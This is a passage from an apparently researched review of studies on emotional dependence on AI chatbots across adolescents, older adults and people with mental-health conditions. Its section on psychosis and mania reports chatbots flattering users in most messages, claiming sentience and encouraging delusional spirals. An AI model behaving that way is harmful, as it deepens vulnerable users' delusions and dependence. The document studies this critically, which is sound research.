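| Anxiety | Dependence on AI | 0.08 |
| Dependence on AI | Depression | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Dependence on AI | Anxiety | 0.02 (not significant) |

Distress came before dependence, and there was no sign that dependence led to later distress. By a rough calculation, the sample was large enough to rule out a coefficient above about 0.05 for that second effect, at least over these few months and if the model is right.

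Huang and colleagues also looked at why adolescents used AI. Those who were more depressed in spring were somewhat more likely in autumn to use AI to escape from problems or to avoid being alone. Adolescents who had these motives in spring became more dependent. Using AI for fun or for information did not predict later dependence. The indirect effects of depression on dependence through these motives were tiny, at 0.008 for escape and 0.005 for social motives, so the motives account for only a small part of the link.

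The main weakness is that "AI" included voice assistants such as Siri, and ChatGPT did not yet exist in spring 2022. (The paper says adolescents saw a definition of AI that names ChatGPT, so it must have misreported the wording or the dates, unless the researchers changed the wording between surveys.) A 13-year-old can hardly confide in a 2022 voice assistant the way he can in a current chatbot, so the null result for harm may not hold for today's products.

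Huang and colleagues also report that the share of dependent adolescents rose from 17 to 24 percent, but their cut-off was low. They counted adolescents as dependent if they averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Someone who answered 2 to four of the five statements and 3 to the other would qualify.

Two surveys also can't fully separate lasting differences between adolescents from changes within each adolescent. Adolescents who are generally more anxious may also be generally more drawn to AI, even if becoming more anxious doesn't make anyone more dependent.

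A newer study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots later had more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Yet feeling supported by chatbots at the second survey also predicted less loneliness at the third. The study measured support rather than dependence, and its students were older than Huang and colleagues' participants, but it suggests that the influence may also run from chatbots to distress, both easing and worsening it. A more demanding model, meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, did not produce a usable result.

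There is little other evidence to compare with these two studies, and the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* calls longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited." Cross-sectional work suggests that emotional abuse may be another origin of both distress and dependence. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who reported more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI, and anxiety accounted for only a small part of the link between abuse and dependence. A girl whose parents belittle her may want a listener who doesn't, whether or not she has become anxious. But the researchers did not ask whether adolescents used AI for emotional support, so this is a guess.

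### Older adults

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* describes a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. In the previous three months, 168 of them (39 percent) had talked with AI for company, to share everyday experiences or feelings, or to seek reassurance. The researchers used a broad definition of companionship use that included any such conversation. A quarter of the 168 used AI this way on at least five days a week. The researchers recruited participants through selected health centers and communities, so the 39 percent does not describe older people in Guangzhou generally.

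Users had fewer relatives and friends to turn to than nonusers, and a third had very limited social networks, compared with 17 percent of nonusers. This fits the idea that older people who start using chatbots for company particularly need company. However, users were barely more likely to live alone (17 percent compared with 15) or to have lost someone close in the past year (19 percent compared with 17).

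Users were less lonely than non-users, even though they had fewer people to turn to. After adjusting for health, income and other circumstances, the difference on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9 was 1.6 points among people with few social ties and 0.7 points among people with many. AI may help most for people who have little human company, but people with many social ties were less lonely to begin with, which left less room for a difference. Cheerful people may also be more willing to try a chatbot, which could account for some of the difference between users and non-users.

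More dependent users were lonelier. Among people with similar social networks who used AI equally often, each additional point of dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. How often people used AI was not significantly related to loneliness. More dependent users also tended to have fewer human ties (a correlation of −0.30).

Together, the two results suggest that users with average social networks would be as lonely as similar nonusers only if their dependence were about 1.6 points above the users' average. Most dependent users in this sample were therefore probably no lonelier than people who did not use AI for company. Dependence may still have made them lonelier than they would otherwise have been, which a cross-sectional survey cannot establish or rule out.

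The average dependence score among users was 2.69, compared with 1.45 in the ChatGPT trial. This difference doesn't show that older people are more dependent, because the two studies used different questions and included different kinds of users. The Guangzhou researchers wrote their own four questions, one of which asks only whether people rely on AI to calm down when upset, and asked them only of people who already used AI for companionship. The ChatGPT trial included people who had no interest in using ChatGPT for companionship.

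### Children under 13 and people with dementia

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, and 29 percent of those who used any AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of these young AI users showed at least one of the three signs of dependency, compared with 36 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the youngest users are the most dependent, because one of the signs involved homework, and older teenagers have more of it. Kim and colleagues included 11- and 12-year-olds but did not measure dependence. None of these surveys covers children under 9, who may have trouble answering a questionnaire about needing a chatbot.

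The Guangzhou researchers excluded people in care homes and anyone who could not give informed consent or answer the questions, and they did not accept answers from relatives. Their results therefore provide almost no evidence about people with dementia. Someone with severe memory loss might forget that a chatbot is not a person, or forget having talked to it an hour ago. They might become distressed when it is taken away but be unable to explain why. They could also benefit from a chatbot that responds patiently however often they repeat a story. Researchers studying these effects would need to rely on caregivers' observations and records of use, because the usual questionnaires require people to remember and judge their own behavior.

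## Depression, anxiety, psychosis and other mental-health conditions

People who are depressed or anxious are more likely to turn to a chatbot for support, and they tend to score higher on measures of dependence. It is less clear whether their symptoms cause the dependence, and the best estimate of that effect is small. For psychosis, researchers have documented alarming cases but don't know how common they are. Good evidence on autism and ADHD is missing.

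Most studies measure symptoms, not diagnoses. They ask people how often they have recently felt hopeless or panicky, so a "depressed" participant may never have seen a doctor about it. Diel and colleagues describe one exception, a survey of 283 people with mental-health problems. Some reported relying on chatbots too much, becoming emotionally attached or withdrawing from other people. But the survey included only people with mental-health problems, so it can't show whether they have these experiences more often than other users.

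### Why seeking help from a chatbot is not dependence

In November 2025, Dorit Hadar Shoval and her colleagues surveyed 584 Israeli adults who had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar tool in the past year. Nearly a third had used AI for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health (Gawel 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). Their preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, gives the figure as 29.3 percent overall and 47.0 percent among people in severe distress. Distress was the main predictor of seeking support from AI, and it largely explained why people with attachment anxiety did so more often.

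These figures do not show how many people are dependent, because the researchers counted anyone who had sought support even once, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026). A woman who has a panic attack at night and asks ChatGPT once how to slow her breathing is included in the 47 percent. She would be dependent if she came to feel that she couldn't get through a night without it.

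Some questionnaires don't clearly separate dependence from distress. If a dependence scale asks whether people use AI to calm down when they are upset, distressed people will tend to score higher because they are upset more often. This may account for part of the link between distress and dependence.

*The Relational Amplifier*, which appears to analyze the same 584 people, used an adapted attachment questionnaire to measure how anxious people felt about their relationship with AI. Seeing AI as more humanlike was associated with less anxiety among people with little distress, but more among highly distressed people. This hints that distress might make seeking help from AI less comfortable. Fear of losing a source of comfort is close to emotional dependence, but participants answered the survey only once, and the scale is new.

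### Depression

Depression can make human contact feel like too much work. A depressed man may have several good friends and still not call any of them, because he would have to sound cheerful or explain why he has been silent for a month. He can type to a chatbot from bed. If he does this every evening, his friends hear from him even less, and he may come to need the chatbot because he lacks the energy to contact anyone else. This differs from loneliness because he has people to turn to.

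The best test is still Huang and colleagues' study of Chinese adolescents, in which depression predicted later dependence but not the reverse. The coefficient was only 0.10, so depression would be of little use for identifying which teenagers will become dependent. Of the 36 articles on AI dependence in Diel and colleagues' review, 19 were cross-sectional correlational studies and this was the only longitudinal correlational study. A later year-long study found that mental-health status was not a significant predictor.

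If Huang and colleagues are right, a newspaper that cites a one-time survey as proof that chatbots make people depressed has probably reversed cause and effect. This mistake, called reverse causation, can also happen in the opposite direction. Someone who stays up until four every night with a companion chatbot may become depressed from lack of sleep, and a one-time survey would make it look as if depression had made them susceptible.

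### What Replika users wrote before and after they started

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, by Yunhao Yuan and colleagues, used Reddit posts to study how people changed over time. The researchers searched a Replika forum for people who used phrases such as "my Replika", then compared what each person wrote anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum.

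This comparison alone would mislead if Reddit users in general were becoming gloomier, so the researchers added three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people who posted in forums about films or cute animals and had not posted about AI assistants.

To make the groups similar, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user from the first year's posts alone. The estimate was based on how often people posted, which words they used, and how many of their posts showed signs of depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness, suicidal thoughts or grief. The researchers then compared people with similar estimates, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The matching was fairly loose, since the groups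 still differed by up to 0.23 standard deviations on some characteristics.

Finally, they calculated a "difference in differences":

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

By this measure, signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts all increased among Replika users relative to every comparison group. The differences were small in absolute terms. The difference for loneliness was apparently about half a percentage point, or five posts in a thousand. The differences were 1.3 to 1.8 points for depression and 0.6 to 1.4 points for suicidal thoughts.

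The changes within each group tell a more complicated story. The table shows how much the share of posts with each sign rose or fell from the first year to the second. (The paper calls these figures only "mean differences", but they fit its other results if they are proportional changes.)

| Posts with signs of | Replika users | ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini forums | Voice-assistant forums | No AI forums |
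|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +3% | −43% | −47% | −30% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −19% | −10% | −17% |
| Depression | +8% | +3% | +18% | −4% |
| Anxiety | +2% | 0% | +33% | −6% |

Replika users wrote only slightly more lonely posts than before. The gap opened mainly because the comparison groups wrote far fewer. Matching could have caused some of this. A film fan matched to a lonely Replika user has to be someone who wrote unusually many lonely posts that year. That fan may just have had a bad year and would then probably be less lonely the next, while many Replika users may be lonely every year. A gap would then appear even if Replika had no effect. The finding on suicidal thoughts is more worrying, because signs of them did increase among Replika users.

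Matching also can't account for differences that the first year of Reddit posts doesn't reveal. Two people can write similar posts for a year, and then one of them loses his wife, downloads Replika and starts writing about grief. The statistical method removes the effect of stable differences between people, but not the effect of a bereavement just before the starting date.

The starting date is also a problem because some people had probably used Replika for months before they posted about it, so their "before" year includes Replika use. By definition, nobody had posted in a Replika forum before their starting date. One user, whose post the researchers paraphrase, wrote of losing friends, being driven a bit crazy by loneliness and wondering whether Replika could help. If the researchers counted such posts, as their description of collecting users' entire Reddit histories suggests, joining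 the forum would by itself add lonely posts to the second year.

The Reddit part of the study didn't measure dependence, but the 18 interviews come closer to measuring it. The researchers recruited the interviewees separately, from companion-chatbot communities, and describe relationships that began with curiosity, grew into reliance, and became a strong bond, with some users afraid of losing the chatbot. One interviewee had lost a partner and chose a celebrity character on Character.AI who was positive in a similar way to the partner. Another practiced a difficult conversation with a friend on a chatbot, which helped. A third said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me," and described trying to put human connection first but ending up in bed, chatting with Replika.

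The last account fits the idea that an easy alternative makes human company seem harder. But it comes from one person, and the interviews can't show how many of the 1,984 Reddit users had similar experiences. Aalto University says the findings don't definitively show whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

### Social anxiety

A socially anxious person wants company but expects to be judged, so she may rehearse a phone call for an hour and then not make it. A chatbot doesn't laugh at her or hold an awkward remark against her, so she can talk to it without that fear. The danger is that she avoids people more and never finds out that most of them wouldn't have judged her either. But she could also use the chatbot for practice, as the interviewee did for a difficult conversation, and become less afraid.

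Several cross-sectional studies fit the first possibility. In one study from Diel and colleagues' review, people with more social anxiety were lonelier and dwelt more on their troubles, and both were associated with problematic chatbot use. The strength of these associations depended on how much people saw the chatbot as having a mind. Other studies in the review link social exclusion and low self-esteem to problematic use, partly through social anxiety.

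None of this establishes that social anxiety comes first. Huang and colleagues measured anxiety in general, which includes feeling tense or panicky for reasons unrelated to other people. The study of vocational students suggests that chatbot support may also affect social anxiety. To learn more, researchers would need to follow socially anxious people from before they start using a chatbot and record whether they use it to prepare for conversations or to avoid them.

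### Psychosis and mania

A delusion is a false belief held despite strong evidence against it. A friend will probably look doubtful if someone claims to have discovered faster-than-light travel, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may call the idea brilliant and suggest a next step. A chatbot that is available and encouraging at four in the morning could be especially harmful during mania, a state of abnormally high energy in which people often sleep little and make grand plans.

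*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some had responded to a survey advertised through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few. All of the participants or their families had reported psychological harm. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

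The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the whole collection. On a sample they also labeled themselves, the model agreed with their majority verdict 78 percent of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or affirmed the user, and in 21 percent the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

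All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest toward the chatbot. After a romantic message from either side, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it otherwise would have. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are going to talk for hours anyway may be more likely to become romantic. Jared Moore, the study's lead author, told Harrison Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," the delusional spirals (*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, 2026).

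The study can't show who is susceptible to delusions. It has no comparison group of heavy users without delusions, who might express just as much affection. Only four participants gave their age and gender, and the researchers had no official diagnoses, so some of the 19 may have had psychotic episodes before. The study also can't show how common such cases are. Company data are more useful for that.

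Delusion and dependence are separate problems, although one person can have both. A man who believes that ChatGPT has helped him overturn physics may not care about its company and might be as happy to explain his theory to Claude, while a woman who can't sleep without saying goodnight to her Replika may know that it is software. The chat logs give some support for this distinction. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the user would voice a delusion were about 0.4 times the usual odds.

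Dependence and delusion occur together when the delusion is about the chatbot. Some participants believed that their chatbot was a unique, conscious being and feared that the company would erase it. They devised rituals and coded messages to carry its personality from one conversation to the next. Anyone who believed this would be distressed at separation and so would score high on a dependence questionnaire, but reducing their use might not help much while the belief remained.

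Other evidence is limited. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" in Diel and colleagues' review, six contained no new data. The evidence on mania comes from a study, described in Ynetnews' *Is AI making your crisis worse?*, in which chatbots gave the most concerning responses in simulated conversations involving psychosis and mania. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviors characteristic of such spirals.

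### Autism and ADHD

Researchers have plausible reasons to expect more dependence among autistic people and people with ADHD, but little data to test that expectation. Diel and colleagues' summary of factors associated with problematic use lists depression, social anxiety, loneliness and seeing chatbots as human, but not autism or ADHD.

Some autistic people find conversation tiring because they have to interpret tone and facial expressions while the other person waits for an answer. A text chatbot removes most of that work and can discuss a favorite subject for hours without getting bored. This could make it useful company, a replacement for harder human contact, or both. ADHD may instead lead to problematic use without emotional dependence, because a person who acts on impulse and finds it hard to stop an absorbing activity may open a chatbot many times a day without feeling much for it.

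Many autistic people are also lonely or anxious, so researchers who run a simple survey might attribute dependence to autism when loneliness or anxiety is the cause. They would have to compare autistic and non-autistic users who are about equally lonely and anxious, and measure emotional need separately from loss of control.

### Benefits for distressed users

Many distressed people also say that chatbots have helped them. The best-known early example is the survey, described earlier, in which most students who used Replika were lonely but felt supported. Bethanie Maples and colleagues, who published it in 2024, also found that 3 percent of the 1,006 students, or about 30 people, credited Replika with stopping them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and recruited current users, who are more likely than former ones to think well of the product. The version of Replika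 they used ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

Clinical trials provide stronger evidence, but they tested chatbots designed for therapy. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of Therabot, in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people who know they aren't getting help yet have little reason to expect to feel better.

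A larger trial tested a chatbot called Kai on almost 1,000 distressed Israeli students. According to The Jerusalem Post, the researchers assigned them to Kai, in-person group therapy with psychologists or a waiting list. Kai reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, but The Washington Times (2026) reports no significant difference in symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Anat Shoshani, who led the study, is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. Kai has a human support team on call, so the trial is weak evidence of what happens when a depressed student confides in a companion app.

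In the Kai trial, 61 percent of users kept using the chatbot throughout the 12 weeks, on three days a week on average. The researchers count this as a success, since people often abandon mental-health apps. Researchers studying dependence might see the same figure as a warning sign. Distinguishing healthy use from dependence would require further questions, such as whether students felt able to stop once they were better.

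It is unclear whether feeling emotionally close to a chatbot makes it more helpful. The University of Sussex's *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* describes feedback from 4,000 users of a mental-health app. Those who felt close to the chatbot reported more benefit. A bond may help people say things they have told nobody else. But people may also grow fond of a chatbot because it helped them, and those who felt nothing for the app had less reason to stay and give feedback. If the bond does help, making a chatbot colder to prevent dependence could also remove some of the benefit.

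### The people missing from follow-up studies

Even a study that follows people over time can miss the effect of mental illness, because very unwell people are often the first to stop answering surveys. In a hypothetical study of 200 severely depressed users and 800 others, three quarters of the depressed users who are dependent on chatbots drop out, compared with a quarter of the other depressed users and a fifth of everyone else.

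| | Severely depressed | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 200 | 800 |
| Become dependent | 40 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| Still in the study at the end | 130 | 640 |
| Dependent, among those still in the study | 10 (8%) | 32 (5%) |

Severely depressed users were four times as likely to become dependent, but the researchers see a rate of 8 percent compared with 5 percent and may well conclude that depression makes no significant difference.

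Dropout on this scale is realistic, since most people who enrolled in the four-week ChatGPT trial did not finish it. Dropout can also bias results in the opposite direction if people who recover lose interest in both the chatbot and the study. Researchers can check whether those who left were more depressed at the start, but not whether they became worse or more dependent afterward. For example, one of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. A follow-up survey would have recorded this death only as a missing reply.

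## What follow-up over a year shows about motives and habits

In a study that followed 114 adults for a year, people's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use better than their personal characteristics did. What they used it for also seemed to matter more than how often. But the study was small, few participants had serious problems, and it did not measure some of the traits most closely linked to dependence in other research. A larger study that followed Character.AI users found that people who used chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so and that continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being.

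### The five-week experiment

The 114 adults had first taken part in a summer 2024 experiment that Mohit Chandra and colleagues describe in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. For five weeks, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as work stress, relationships or health. Another 60 used AI as they normally would.

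Attachment to AI rose by an average of 61 percent in the first group and 28 percent in the second. These figures make the increase look larger than it was, because the researchers seem to have averaged each person's percentage change. On a five-point scale, a move from 1 to 2 counts as a rise of 100 percent, but a move from 2 to 1 counts as a fall of only 50 percent, so the average can rise even if people's answers merely fluctuate. The difference between the groups, 33 percentage points, is more informative. It was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 64).

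But dependence did not rise more in the first group. By the end, about 15 percent of each group had at least one of five signs of dependence, such as withdrawal or loss of control. People may become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it, or dependence may take longer than five weeks to develop.

Among people assigned to emotional conversations, those who had already used AI more than once a week reported a larger increase in withdrawal than less frequent users, but their attachment seems to have risen less. They may have missed a useful tool more than a companion. However, Chandra and colleagues made so many comparisons of this kind that some differences would appear by chance.

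### Why a weak result for traits is not a null result

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the 149 participants again in August 2025. Ten questions, each rated from 1 to 5, measured problematic use, such as losing sleep because of AI or hiding how much they used it. Nine came from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, but the researchers left out its question about feeling anxious or irritable without access because another questionnaire in the survey covered withdrawal. The score therefore measures trouble regulating use better than it measures emotional dependence.

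The researchers tested nine characteristics together: age, gender, race, education, household size, mental-health status, loneliness, impulsivity and earlier AI use. These explained only 14 percent of the variation in problematic use, adjusted for the number of predictors. Only age was significant, with problematic-use scores 0.24 points higher for each additional standard deviation of age. Only three participants were under 26, so the result provides almost no evidence about students and none about teenagers.

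The other eight characteristics may still matter, because a study of 114 people will miss a true correlation of 0.20 about four times in ten, even before correcting for the number of tests. The estimate for loneliness was close to zero, but its confidence interval includes an association about as strong as the correlation of 0.19 that Liu and colleagues found among Chinese users of companion chatbots. People with a mental-health condition scored 0.21 points higher than others, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to almost half a point. Suh and colleagues call their findings on individual characteristics inconclusive.

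The study was also less likely than usual to detect an effect of loneliness. Chandra and colleagues had deliberately recruited many lonely people, so participants differed less in loneliness than the general public does. The timing of the measurement also mattered. Loneliness in 2024 was almost unrelated to problematic use in 2025 (a correlation of 0.03), but loneliness in 2025 was clearly related to it (0.29). Someone who was lonely one summer may have plenty of friends by the next. Folk and Dunn did find that lonelier people later used chatbots more, but they looked only four months ahead at a time.

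The nine characteristics also did not include attachment anxiety or a tendency to see AI as humanlike, which had some of the strongest links with problematic use in earlier surveys. Because the study left out these traits, it can't show that personality is unimportant.

The 35 participants who didn't return were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and 74 percent of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47 percent of those who stayed. The study may therefore have lost some of the people in whom these traits mattered most. Their motives and their dependence on AI in 2024 had been similar to everyone else's, which is somewhat reassuring.

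### Motives measured a year earlier

At the end of the experiment in 2024, participants also rated four kinds of motive for using AI. For each motive, the table shows how much higher people scored on problematic use a year later for every standard deviation they were above average on that motive. The estimates account for age, education and mental-health status.

| Motive in 2024 | What it means | Difference in problematic use in 2025, in points |
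|---|---|---|
| Social | Relieving loneliness, having something to interact with | 0.33 |
| Escape | Avoiding stress, responsibility or other problems | 0.31 |
| Entertainment | Fun or diversion | 0.29 |
| Instrumental | Finding information, learning, improving one's abilities | 0.20 |
| Average of all four | | 0.37 |

(The paper calls these coefficients standardized, but they match its correlations only if problematic use is in questionnaire points.)

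All five results were statistically significant. The average of the four motives had a correlation of 0.55 with problematic use a year later and accounted for about 30 percent of its variation, twice as much as the nine characteristics combined. Motives measured before the experiment began gave similar results, so the five weeks of assigned conversations did not create the link.

It is less clear which motives matter. When Suh and colleagues put all four into one model, none was significant on its own, because people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. The researchers conclude that the strength of people's motivation mattered but its type did not, though a study this small could easily miss a difference between types. In *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, however, escape and social motives were the top predictors of AI dependence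 in all four models tested. Social anxiety was also important, so that study does not support dismissing traits. Among the Chinese adolescents in Huang and colleagues' study, using AI to escape problems or avoid being alone predicted later dependence, but using it for fun or information did not.

The results may conflict because Huang and colleagues accounted for how dependent the adolescents already were. Suh and colleagues could not, because they had no measure of problematic use from 2024. Some of their participants may already have had trouble regulating their use by then and been enthusiastic about AI for every purpose. In that case, their motives would predict problems a year later even though the motives had not come before the problems.

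Motives also partly reflect personal characteristics. Participants' overall motivation in June 2024 correlated at 0.73 with their motivation 14 months later, making it about as stable as many personality traits. Mental health may also shape motives. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using conversational AI for companionship but not for learning. Suh and colleagues suggest that screening users at sign-up may be the wrong approach for companies. That may be true of screening by age or diagnosis, but companies could instead ask new users what they want from the chatbot.

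### Using AI to manage feelings

People with stronger motives might have more problems because they use AI more often or because they use it for different things. To compare these explanations, Suh and colleagues asked participants in 2025 how often they used each of 13 chatbots and took each person's highest answer. They measured emotional use with two statements, one about using AI to manage feelings and the other about using it to overcome certain difficulties.

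The calculation for social motives shows how the comparison works. All the numbers are in standard deviations.

1. People whose social motives in 2024 were one standard deviation above average scored 0.60 higher on emotional use in 2025.
2. Among people with equally strong social motives, those one standard deviation higher on emotional use scored 0.62 higher on problematic use.
3. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.37. The whole association between social motives and problematic use was 0.48, so emotional use accounts for about 77 percent of it. The remaining 0.11 was not statistically significant.

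For frequency of use, the two links were 0.33 and 0.32, which gives an indirect effect of only 0.10, or 22 percent. The pattern was the same for the other motives:

| Motive in 2024 | Whole association | Part through emotional use | Part through frequency of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.48 | 0.37 (77%) | 0.10 (22%) |
| Escape | 0.46 | 0.24 (52%) | 0.08 (17%) |
| Entertainment | 0.42 | 0.24 (57%) | 0.08 (19%) |
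| Instrumental | 0.30 | 0.28 (94%) | 0.12 (39%) |

The percentages for instrumental motives add up to more than 100 because the researchers estimated each part separately, and people who used AI frequently also tended to use it for their feelings. In a model that included frequency, emotional use and two other kinds of purpose, the part through emotional use was still 0.21 to 0.32 for every motive, while the part through frequency shrank to 0.03 to 0.05.

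The most surprising result is that people with instrumental motives, who wanted AI for practical purposes, tended to have more problematic use a year later, almost entirely because they also used it emotionally. A bookkeeper who only discusses spreadsheets with ChatGPT would not be at much risk, but her practical reasons for starting may not protect her if she also talks to it each night about her fear of losing her job.

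This account is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Participants answered the questions on emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so the problematic use could have come first.

The questionnaires also overlap. One question about problematic use is whether people turn to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is almost the same as using it to manage feelings. The researchers repeated the analysis without this question, and the indirect effects hardly changed. The phrase "certain difficulties" is also ambiguous because it could include practical problems, such as difficulty with Excel, but each of the two statements on emotional use gave a significant result by itself.

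A more serious weakness is that the study measured how often people used AI, but not for how long. The top answer was "multiple times per day," which could describe someone who asks three quick questions or someone who talks to Replika for hours. A crude measure usually makes a factor look less important than it is. The study shows that frequency is a poor guide to problematic use, but hours of use might be a better one.

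Few participants had much of a problem. The average score was 1.62, only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of 3, and nobody reached 4. The coefficients therefore mostly describe people without a serious problem, and severe cases could have other causes.

The original experiment partly tests whether emotional use causes problems, because the researchers decided who would have emotional conversations. A year later, the people assigned to those conversations averaged 1.68 on problematic use, compared with 1.52 for the others, and the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against a large, lasting effect of five weeks of emotional use, but it is weak evidence about years of use that people choose for themselves.

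On a separate scale from 5 to 20, participants' average dependence on AI rose from 6.0 in June 2024 to 6.9 in August 2025, while their attitudes toward AI became less positive. In the final year, the rise was mainly in over-reliance and excessive use. People may have come to depend on AI more as they do on email, without being especially fond of it. Chatbots also improved considerably during that time, and the study can't separate changes in the products from changes in the people.

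### A year of using Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, the longer follow-up of Character.AI users, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used the platform for more than a month. After an average of 12 months, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

Both surveys measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to tell chatbots personal things. Each additional standard deviation of intensity in the first survey predicted later scores that were 0.43 standard deviations higher for intensity, 0.32 higher for companionship use and 0.28 higher for self-disclosure. It also predicted about twice the odds of still using chatbots.

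As in the team's earlier survey, most of the questions on "intensity" are about emotional connection to chatbots and their place in daily life. The finding may therefore mean only that people who are emotionally involved with chatbots tend to stay involved, not that a habit grows into a relationship.

Part of the link also arises because people with low intensity were more likely to quit, and the researchers gave all 108 people who quit a score of zero on all three measures. Among the 331 who continued, early intensity still predicted how much people said they used chatbots for companionship (0.28). It did not significantly predict companionship use when the researchers identified that use from people's descriptions of their chatbots (0.10).

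People who kept up intensive use also tended to have lower well-being at the second survey, even after accounting for their well-being at the first. The indirect effect of early intensity through later intensity was tiny, at −0.03 standard deviations, or roughly 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. The indirect effect was −0.02 for self-disclosure and for companionship as people described it, and not significant for self-reported companionship use. Early use had no significant direct association with later well-being, so on these estimates someone who used Character.AI heavily at the first survey and then lost interest would not be noticeably worse off.

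### Whether chatbots replace time with people

Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots lower well-being by replacing human company. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (coefficient −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect effect on well-being of about −0.02. The results for companionship use and self-disclosure were almost the same.

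The coefficients don't support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and well-being. For intensity of use, the part of the link that did not go through in-person contact was −0.06, more than twice as large as the part that did. The −0.06 estimate fell just short of statistical significance, but that doesn't show there was no effect.

Also, the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's time with others went down. To show displacement, researchers would have to find that people who use chatbots more at one time later see others less than they did before.

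A few people could also have stopped seeing their friends even though the average effect was small. Zhang and colleagues didn't test which users were more likely to withdraw from others, and they list loneliness, attachment style and motives among the traits that future studies should examine.

Dropout may also have biased these results. Nearly 63 percent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they no longer used the recruitment site. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so heavy users with high well-being were especially likely to be missing. Their absence can make heavy use look worse for well-being than it is. Dropout could also hide harm if some heavy users left because their lives had become much worse.

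The researchers corrected for dropout by estimating from the first survey how likely each person was to return, but this can't account for later events that affected who dropped out.

### Bringing old habits to a new chatbot

People who bond with one chatbot may also tend to bond with the next. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI about their companions. They then asked 110 of these users to talk to a plain new chatbot, Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. Those who felt most strongly about their own companion also tended to feel most strongly about Study Bot, even in the first week.

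This fits the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which people who had used companion chatbots before tended to end up more dependent. It also suggests that something besides the product and the current conversation matters, though some people may just give high ratings to everything.

Hwang and colleagues report that ratings of Study Bot fell in the second week and then moved closer to ratings of people's own companions. The table shows how many points lower Study Bot's average ratings were than those of people's own companions, on a seven-point scale. "Withdrawal" means expecting to feel restless or troubled without the chatbot.

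| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Withdrawal | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Attachment was nearly as close to its final level in the first week as in the fourth, so the later rise looks more like a recovery from a dip in the second week than a growing relationship. Withdrawal, which is closer to emotional dependence, did not catch up. As in the five-week experiment, people could feel attached to a chatbot fairly quickly without coming to need it.

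Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and Hwang and colleagues say less engaged participants were more likely to leave, which could by itself raise the later averages. They also call Study Bot generic, but its instructions began by describing it as an AI companion, so the results may not apply to someone who uses Copilot to fix a formula.

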